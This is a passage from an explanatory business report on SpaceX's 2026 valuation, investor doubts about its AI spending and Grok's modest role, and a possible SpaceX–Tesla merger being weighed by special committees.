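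SpaceX also sold only about 5 percent of its shares in June, and Musk can't sell any of his until 2027. A fairly small group of buyers and sellers has therefore set the price for the whole company.

### From August to December

In August, skeptics questioned whether SpaceX could earn back its AI spending. The October results partly resolved that question, and the doubts shifted to how long customers would keep renting and how much more SpaceX would have to borrow. Opinion of Grok also improved briefly in August, when Axios counted Musk among AI's comebacks, but Grok contributed little to the better financial results in October.

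By December, investors were also considering a possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla. Musk had told them in October that it was a "good idea" and that both companies had set up special committees to consider it. On December 3, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed that she was leading Tesla's committee, but said there was no agreement and no guarantee of one. SpaceX's shares fell more than 5 percent the next day, according to 金融界's *美股异动* (2026). A merger would put xAI's results inside the accounts of an even larger company, making them still harder for outsiders to judge.

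Musk doesn't appear to have mentioned his three-year deadline again. In August, he returned to the story of SpaceX's failed launches in another exchange with Diamandis, but his newer predictions were about the next Grok model or revenue at the end of 2027. Analysts haven't adopted May 2029 as a test either. The closest they come is Morningstar's view that nobody will know before 2028 whether data centers in orbit can succeed, which is unrelated to how good Grok is.
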